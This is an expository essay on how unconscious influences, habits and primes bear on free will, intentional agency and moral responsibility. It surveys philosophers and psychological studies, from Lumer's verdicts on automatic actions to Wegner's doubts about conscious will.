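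Most people don't seem to accept Levy's strict condition. Simmons, Krasich and colleagues (2025), in *Does conscious perception render agents more responsible?*, ran three online studies with stories about people who had perceived important information either consciously or only unconsciously. Participants held the characters at least partly responsible even without conscious perception, whether the outcome was good or bad. They held characters who had consciously perceived the information more responsible, as long as it was accurate and available to be seen. For bad outcomes, this difference depended on whether participants thought the character should and could have noticed the information.

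These judgements fit both the surgeon's case and the view that awareness increases responsibility by degrees. They don't show that Levy is wrong, since people might blame others more than they deserve. The stories also told participants what the characters had perceived. In real cases we seldom know this, and a person who says she didn't notice something may have a reason to lie.

### Do all the influences add up to no freedom?

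Robert Sapolsky thinks studies of this kind help to show that nobody is free. *Why Evolution Is True's Robert Sapolsky gets interviewed about his new book on free will (2023)* quotes his explanation that some causes of a choice can operate in the seconds before it, as when a terrible smell makes people more socially conservative, while others go back years. To prove free will, he says, someone would have to find the neurons that caused an action and show that they would have done exactly the same thing regardless of the rest of the brain, the surroundings, and the person's hormones and culture.

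Nobody meets this standard, but it is a strange one. Balaguer, in *Sapolsky Freedom and Libertarian Freedom*, asks why anyone would want to make decisions that their own preferences, deliberations and education did not influence. The standard also conflicts with the idea that free people respond to reasons. If the neurons behind Nora's vote would have done the same thing whatever else happened in her brain, she would have voted the same way whatever reasons she had, even if she had heard that Marsh had stolen from a school fund.

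Sapolsky might mean that each influence removes some control and that together they remove all of it. But many influences give people control. Learning to read let Nora compare the candidates, and a good night's sleep would have helped her concentrate. Smells and the order of names may work against her reasons, but they can also offset each other, and most of the effects that have held up are modest.

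He might instead mean that all the causes together settle what a person does. This argument is more serious, but it is the argument from determinism, and the findings about smells and hunger add little to it. If it succeeds, a careful decision is no freer than one swayed by a smell. Compatibilists usually reply that it matters which causes settled the choice.

His remaining argument is about luck. According to Philosophy Now's *Determined by Robert Sapolsky*, he thinks that factors entirely outside our control make us who we are. Situationist experiments add luck in the situations people face. In one study that Warmke describes, people were twice as likely to agree to deliver some documents if they had just left a public toilet, which was largely a matter of luck. Michael Zimmerman, a philosopher who has written on moral luck, accepts that nobody fully controls the situations they face but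 still thinks that people are to blame for wrongs they freely choose in them. Pereboom and the compatibilists have long disagreed about whether such choices can be free when luck also shaped the person making them, and evidence about unconscious influences can't resolve that dispute.

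## What do unaware choices imply about agents and their intentions?

Robert Sapolsky denies that people have either free will or agency. The influence of luck doesn't establish that people lack agency, because a person shaped by luck can still act on her own aims. Evidence about unaware choices seems to threaten agency more, since it suggests that people's aims and intentions may have less to do with their behaviour than they think.

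Many philosophers explain action by its causes. According to what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the standard theory, people act intentionally when their beliefs, desires and intentions cause their behaviour in the right way. When Nora marks her ballot for Marsh, her desire for better schools, her belief that Marsh will improve them and her intention to vote for Marsh together cause her hand to move. Some philosophers reject this theory and think that a person can start an action without any reason or prior intention.

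The standard theory has trouble with anything people do without an intention, which could be a great deal. Lumer (2017), in *Automatic Actions*, cites psychologists who say that people consciously control only 5% of their actions. Nobody has an agreed way to count actions, so the figure is little more than a guess, but everyone does many things without thinking. The philosopher Markus Schlosser asks how much of this behaviour is still intentional if psychologists are right to call it automatic.

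### Coffee, tennis and a bear

Carruthers (2025), in *Illusions of Intentionality*, thinks the standard theory leaves out much of what people do. Someone who makes coffee every morning reaches for the grinder because walking into the kitchen triggers the routine. If you asked her why, she would say she wanted coffee and had to grind the beans first. Carruthers thinks this is false, because she had no such goal, even unconsciously. A hiker who runs from a bear may likewise say she wanted to get to safety, when in his view fear moved her directly.

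Fast skills raise a similar problem. A tennis serve at 125 miles an hour reaches the receiver in about half a second, and he needs almost that long to see anything consciously. A faster visual system guides most of his stroke, but afterwards he says he saw the topspin and decided to hit across the court. Carruthers calls this an "illusion of intentionality". He thinks that people interpret their own behaviour with the same mental faculty they use to interpret others, and that this faculty supplies goals that weren't there.

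His best evidence comes from mistakes. Someone goes upstairs on a gloomy afternoon to fetch nail scissors, switches on the bathroom light and finds herself brushing her teeth. This shows that a cue can start a routine without the usual goal, but not that the goal is missing on ordinary days. If the coffee drinker ran out of beans, she would probably look for another packet, which is hard to explain if she wasn't trying to make coffee.

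An action can also be controlled in one respect and automatic in another. In *Movements of the Mind*, the philosopher Wayne Wu emphasises that automaticity pervades action, and denies that every mental process is either controlled or automatic. The tennis player meant to return the serve, so he controlled his stroke in that respect, but the angle of his wrist was automatic. Carruthers may be right that the player never consciously chose a backhand, but the player did intend to hit the ball back.

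### Plans that work without attention

Different kinds of intention guide an action at different stages. Nora arrived at the polling station planning to vote for Doyle, which philosophers call a distal intention because it concerned the future. In the booth she gave up that plan and formed an intention to vote for Marsh then and there, called a proximal intention. Her brain then had to settle details she never thought about, such as how hard to press the pen. The philosopher Elisabeth Pacherie calls the states that specify these details motor intentions. She thinks distal intentions usually lead to proximal ones, which lead to motor ones. If Nora had kept to her plan, it would have led to a proximal intention to vote for Doyle.

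People can also skip the middle stage. The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer distinguishes intentions that name only a goal, such as getting more exercise, from those that specify what to do and when, such as going for a run after work on Monday. Lumer points out that the second kind can take effect without any further decision. For example, someone who plans to post a letter on the way to work and carries it in her hand may post it while thinking about something else.

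In one experiment, people had to press a button as soon as they saw a signal. Researchers briefly showed a black disc and then a black ring, which hid the disc so well that people reported seeing only the ring. But they pressed about 160 to 165 milliseconds after the disc appeared, regardless of when the ring followed. They must have been reacting to the disc, which they never consciously saw, so they can't have formed a conscious intention to press in response to it.

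Fred Dretske's distinction between triggering and structuring causes explains how such a press can still be intentional. When someone flips a switch and a light comes on, flipping the switch is the triggering cause. The structuring cause is the electrician's wiring of the switch to the light, without which flipping the switch would have done nothing. In the experiment, the disc triggered the press, but people's earlier decision to follow the instructions had set up the connection between the two.

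Lumer applies this to a gangster who has hidden a bomb under a road that he can see only through a narrow gap. An accomplice tells him that his enemy's car is next, and he resolves to press the button the moment a car appears. He may press it before he has consciously seen the car, but he can hardly claim in court that he killed unintentionally, because his earlier conscious intention was a cause of what he did.

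An unnoticed trigger therefore doesn't threaten agency when the person's own plan gave it its effect. Nora never planned to vote for whoever came first, so she didn't set up whatever makes people favour the top name. This explains why the order of the names seems foreign to her better than her unawareness of its effect does.

### The driver who turns left

Felletti (2018), in *Habitual actions, Action Slips, and the Standard Theory of Action*, discusses a driver who means to stop at the supermarket on her way home but turns left at the usual junction and drives straight home. Romdenh-Romluc, in *Force of Habit*, describes a similar mistake in which she is cycling to a picnic on a Saturday, starts to daydream and turns off towards work.

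Felletti considers whether such slips refute the standard theory. If an intention had caused Lena's turn in the right way, the turn would have been intentional. It wasn't, so no intention caused it in that way. But the turn was a habitual action, so at least some habitual actions lack the causes the theory requires.

A defender could say that Lena also had an automatic intention to turn left. Felletti objects that Lena would then have committed herself to two incompatible plans, which would make her irrational, when she seems merely distracted. Another defence is that Lena was acting on her intention to go shopping but failed to carry it out, as people misspell words in letters they write on purpose. Felletti worries that this doesn't explain what made Lena turn left. She thinks neither the argument nor the replies are conclusive.

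Dretske's distinction supplies the missing explanation. Lena chose this route long ago and has followed it hundreds of times, and her earlier intentions connected the junction with a left turn. The junction then triggered the turn because she wasn't paying enough attention to stop it. Those earlier intentions therefore still help to explain what she did.

It is less clear that this makes the turn intentional. Lumer thinks that when people acquire a habit by following a general intention, their later habitual actions are intentional, even if they have since changed their minds. He admits that this can seem odd, but compares it to regretting a letter after posting it, when the sender has still intentionally brought about its arrival. The comparison doesn't quite fit Lena, because for years she had intended to turn left only when going straight home, and that day she was going shopping. The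 junction looks the same on shopping days, so her habit extended to a case that her intention never covered.

A better description is that Lena turned left, but not intentionally. Felletti mentions two ways to count the turn as an action without an intention behind it. Ezio Di Nucci appeals to a passive kind of control, which Lena had because she could have stopped as soon as she noticed her mistake. Bill Pollard thinks a habit has a purpose of its own, which the person doesn't need to have in mind. Di Nucci's proposal fits Lena better, since she had a different purpose that day. It also distinguishes her turn from a reflex that she couldn't have stopped.

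### Lumer's verdicts

Lumer defends the standard theory by examining each kind of unaware influence separately. He begins with automatic behaviour and goes on to other influences in *Unconscious Motives and Actions* (Lumer 2019). The table gives his main verdicts.

| What happens | Example | Is it an action? | Is the person responsible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cue triggers an earlier plan | Posting the letter | Yes, an intentional one | Usually |
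| Someone acts from a habit she trained or intended | Changing gear | Yes, an intentional one | Usually |
| Someone acts from a habit she picked up by mere repetition | Biting her nails | No | Only if she could stop it and ought to |
| A prime affects a conscious decision | Trying harder after reading words about success | Yes | Yes |
| A hidden motive affects a conscious decision | Rejecting a man who resembles an ex-husband | Yes, but less fully her own | It depends on the case |
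| Something alters how she carries out a decision | Throwing darts badly at a picture of a friend | Yes, but missing isn't intentional | For missing, only if she should have guarded against it |
| She deliberates unconsciously | Opening a window while absorbed in a lecture | Only in a weak sense | Not directly |

The entry on primes depends on disputed experiments. John Bargh and colleagues gave people a puzzle containing words such as "win" and "achieve". In a second puzzle, these people found 26 words on average, while a comparison group found 21.5. Other researchers failed to reproduce this result or Bargh's finding that people walk more slowly after reading words associated with old age. Lumer accepts that many such effects may not be real and asks what would follow if some were.

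Lumer argues that a prime makes certain options or considerations come to mind more easily, but the person still weighs them consciously. People can rarely put exact values on their options, so they form an overall impression, which a prime can influence. Lumer thinks that someone would probably notice if a prime led her towards a clearly worse option, and would correct for it. He therefore concludes that primes hardly affect freedom.

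Hidden motives are more serious. Lumer imagines the head of a hiring committee who rejects the better of two candidates because he unconsciously reminds her of her ex-husband. She exaggerates his faults, overlooks the other candidate's, and believes she is choosing on merit. Her decision is conscious but less free, because she never had the chance to reject one of its motives. Lumer still holds her responsible, because she could have scored the candidates point by point and the importance of the decision gave her a duty to do so.

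Lumer thinks that decisions people reach entirely unconsciously are not free. Like Levy, he believes that a thought has to become conscious before the rest of what a person knows and values can bear on it. A lecturer who unconsciously decides to open a window, for example, considers one goal and one way to achieve it, and may fail to consider that the noise outside will drown out his voice. Such decisions are mostly small, though, and people can usually stop once they notice what they are doing.

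Lumer's conclusion that primes are harmless is probably right for the experiments he discusses, since most offered people options of about equal value. It is less certain in general because it depends on people noticing serious distortions. In the choice-blindness experiments, many people accepted and defended a photograph they had rejected. Lumer also leaves out implicit bias, which may be the most important case of an unnoticed influence that people would reject.

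### Is the feeling of willing an illusion?

Lumer assumes that conscious intentions cause behaviour. The psychologist Daniel Wegner doubted that people have good evidence for this. People believe they cause their actions largely because they feel themselves doing it, and Wegner and Wheatley, in *Apparent Mental Causation*, argue that this feeling comes from an inference. A person feels that she willed an action if she thought of it just beforehand, the thought matched what happened and she was aware of no other cause. As Nahmias (2005) explains, Wegner took this idea from David Hume, who thought that people never perceive one thing causing another. They see one billiard ball strike another, see the second one move, and infer that the first made it move.

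Wegner and Wheatley tested the idea by having a participant and a second player, who was secretly working for the researchers, move a cursor together over a screen of small pictures, using one mouse. Every so often they stopped, and the participant rated how far she had intended the stop. In some rounds the second player forced the cursor to stop at a particular picture, such as a swan. The participant felt more strongly that she had intended the stop if she heard the word "swan" through her headphones one or five seconds before it than if she heard the word 30 seconds before or one second after.

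People also make the opposite mistake when they use a Ouija board, often moving the pointer without feeling that they are doing so. Wegner concluded that the feeling of doing something shows only that "we think we have caused an action", not what produced it.

Even if the feeling of willing is an inference, it can be correct. Someone who infers from wet streets that it has rained is usually right, though a burst pipe will occasionally fool her. Wegner's examples show that the feeling is sometimes mistaken. To show that it is generally mistaken, he would need separate evidence that intentions don't cause actions. Libet's results can't provide this, because his participants had agreed in advance to move and had no reason to choose one moment over another.

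The participants in the mouse game weren't entirely mistaken. They had a hand on the mouse, so they were helping to move the cursor. It was hard to tell who had stopped it, and hearing the right word made them claim more of the credit. We can't infer much from this about someone who acts alone with a clear purpose.

Another reply is that the feeling of willing an action differs from the intention to perform it. A speedometer doesn't drive the car, and a faulty one doesn't show that the engine is off. Similarly, even if the feeling has no effect on the movement, the intention may still cause it.

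Experiments provide direct evidence that intentions affect behaviour. In 2006 Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran combined 47 experiments in which researchers had changed people's intentions. A change of about 0.66 standard deviations in intention led to a change of about 0.36 standard deviations in behaviour. The true effect may be smaller, since journals prefer positive results, and whatever changed the intentions might also have affected behaviour in other ways. But the result would be surprising if intentions had no effect.

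Wegner's defenders could reply that the brain processes underlying an intention fully cause the action, and that it makes no difference whether the intention is conscious. This is much harder to rule out. The standard theory is compatible with this reply, because it requires only that intentions cause actions. But the reply is a problem for Lumer and Levy, who think that people control what they do because they are conscious of it.

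### Good reasons that people don't recognise

The order of the names had no bearing on what Nora cared about, but an influence can be a good reason even when the person doesn't recognise it as one. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly gives the example of Emily, who believes she should finish a doctorate in chemistry. She feels restless and unhappy, and eventually drops out, thinking she is being foolish. But the career never suited her, and her unhappiness was a response to many signs of this that she hadn't put together. Arpaly argues that Emily acts more rationally in leaving than she would if she followed her own judgement.

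Arpaly says something similar about Huckleberry Finn, who believes he is doing wrong when he protects Jim. On their journey down the river, Huck has come to know Jim as a person with hopes and fears like his own. He never concludes that slavery is unjust, but Jim's humanity moves him to act. Arpaly thinks people deserve moral praise when they act for the reasons that make an act right, even if they don't know that these are the right reasons.

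The philosopher Jonathan Bennett had earlier described Huck's choice as a victory of sympathy over a bad morality. This leaves open how much credit Huck deserves. If he can't bear to upset anyone, he might have protected a murderer just as readily, and it was luck that his softness led him to do the right thing. If he would have handed over a murderer but not Jim, his feelings were responding to something that matters morally. Arpaly's claim is convincing only if Huck is closer to the second case, which Mark Twain's novel suggests but can't prove.

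Arpaly's argument applies to blame as well. If Huck deserves credit for a good motive that he misunderstands, the head of the hiring committee may deserve blame for directing her resentment of her ex-husband at another man, whether or not she had a duty to check her judgement. Lumer blames her only for neglecting that duty.

### Expressing a deep self

Chandra Sripada offers an account of why such acts belong to the person. He thinks people are responsible for actions that express their deep self, which consists of the things they care about. Caring involves more than wanting. Someone who cares about her brother wants to help him, but is also glad when he does well and afraid when he is in danger. She thinks he matters, and she wouldn't want to stop caring about him.

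On this view, a person's cares can conflict, and she needn't have examined or approved them. Huck cares about Jim and also about doing what his society calls right, so either choice would have expressed something he cares about. Nora's pull towards the top of the ballot doesn't express anything she cares about. Neither does Lena's left turn, though it came from a routine that was once useful to her.

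It is hard to know what anyone's deep self contains. Research by George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe suggests that people's judgements about this depend on their own values. In one of their studies, participants read about a Christian man who was attracted to other men but believed that this was wrong. Liberals were more likely than conservatives to regard the attraction as part of his true self. This should make us cautious about blaming people for what we think their deep selves contain, though it doesn't show that people have no deep self.

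### Three conclusions about agency

One response to unconscious influences is to limit a person's agency to what she consciously controls. Her skilled movements and unexamined feelings would then be things that happen in her. This makes agency surprisingly small, though not as small as the 5% figure suggests, since conscious plans lie behind many automatic acts. It also implies that Emily was hardly the author of one of her wisest decisions. The view is convincing only to people who already think the conscious mind is the real person.

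Another response is that agency comes in degrees. Lumer partly accepts this, since he says that hidden motives make an action more or less the person's own. Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder argue that people deserve more praise or blame for an act if its motives are deep and fit well with the rest of their personality. A cruel remark from a kind man in a bad mood would then be less his own than the same remark from a man who enjoys hurting people.

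Degrees of agency needn't match degrees of freedom. The shopkeeper facing an armed robber had little freedom but acted on an aim that was entirely her own. Nobody forced Lena to turn, but her turn reflected little of what she wanted that day.

The remaining response is that agency belongs to the whole person over time. David Velleman argued that the standard theory of action leaves the agent out, because a person can disown any particular desire that moves her. He proposed that the desire to act in accordance with reasons plays the agent's role, since nobody can disown that desire while deliberating. Michael Bratman appeals instead to a person's lasting policies about which desires to treat as reasons. If a man has resolved never to act out of spite, that policy represents where he stands, even on a day when he breaks it. Alfred Mele thinks it is a mistake to look for a mental state that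 plays the agent's role, because desires don't deliberate or decide. On his view, the agent is just the human being, who can take part in an action well or badly.

Mele's point is persuasive, and it makes the last two responses easier to combine. If the agent is the whole person, her old plans, skills and unrecognised concerns can all be hers, and an action can reflect them to different degrees. Posting a letter absent-mindedly reflects them strongly. Nora's vote mostly reflects her views about the schools, though the order of the names also contributed slightly.

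This risks counting too much as the agent's own. A woman may have absorbed a prejudice in childhood that she now finds repugnant, and it has been part of her for longer than most of her beliefs. Sripada could say that it isn't part of her deep self if it reflects nothing she cares about. But outsiders often can't tell an unwanted association from contempt that someone won't admit, as with the employers who favoured white applicants.

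### List's checklist

Christian List starts from free will and treats agency as one of its ingredients. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, gives three conditions:

- **Intentional agency:** the person acts on beliefs, desires and similar states in pursuit of goals.
- **Alternative possibilities:** she has more than one course of action open to her.
- **Causal control:** her beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what she does.

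List argues that an AI system that met these conditions would have free will too, and that we should judge whether it does by asking whether treating it as a choosing agent best explains its behaviour.

The second condition seems to require that determinism is false, but List (2023), in *Mechanical Choices*, denies this. He thinks a person can have alternatives as an agent even if physics is deterministic. Many different arrangements of particles could underlie the same beliefs, desires and circumstances, and they might lead to different choices. So the facts about Nora as an agent may leave her vote open even if the facts about her particles determine it. Incompatibilists will reply that her particles are in only one arrangement, which she didn't choose, and that this settles her vote.

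List also disagrees with those who cite Martin Luther to argue that free choices don't need alternatives. He thinks Luther could have recanted, but only by abandoning his values, which he wasn't prepared to do.

Nora meets all three conditions. She has aims and could have voted for Doyle, and if she had stuck to that plan in the booth, she would have marked Doyle's box. The order of the names affected which intention she formed, but List's third condition concerns what happens after a person forms an intention. Lena's left turn fails that condition because her intention to go to the supermarket made no difference. The checklist is therefore better for identifying slips than for identifying influences on what people decide.

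### How people react to the findings

Findings about unaware influences might change how ordinary people think about agency. Murray and Nadelhoffer tested this in three online studies with 1,516 participants, reported in *Not what I expected!*. People read about an experiment on unnoticed influences and about John, a participant who behaved in line with the influence. In one story, based on the dime experiment, John stopped to help. In another, words about achievement led him to cheat in a word game. People then rated John's free will, how much praise or blame he deserved and how surprising the experiment was.

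People who felt more in control of their lives found the experiments more surprising. The more surprised people were, the less free will they attributed to John, but the more praise or blame they thought he deserved. In the first study, the link between surprise and praise or blame was too weak to be conclusive. Murray and Nadelhoffer suggest that people revise their beliefs about free will when the evidence surprises them but defend their belief in responsibility, which matters more in everyday life.

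These studies are weak evidence for that explanation. The researchers measured surprise instead of creating it, so the studies can't show that it changed anyone's view. The researchers had planned different analyses, noticed the pattern only in the third study, and then found it in data they already had. Some people may give high ratings to everything, which would make surprise and responsibility rise together. That wouldn't explain why free will ratings fell as surprise rose, but the fall was small. A person one standard deviation more surprised than average rated John's free will only about 0.2 to 0.3 points lower on a nine-point scale.

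Most people didn't seem to think that the influences had taken away John's free will. The average free will rating was above 7 out of 9 in every story. In a pilot study with 619 people, Murray and Nadelhoffer also found no clear difference in ratings of free will or responsibility between someone who had been exposed to an influence and someone who had not.
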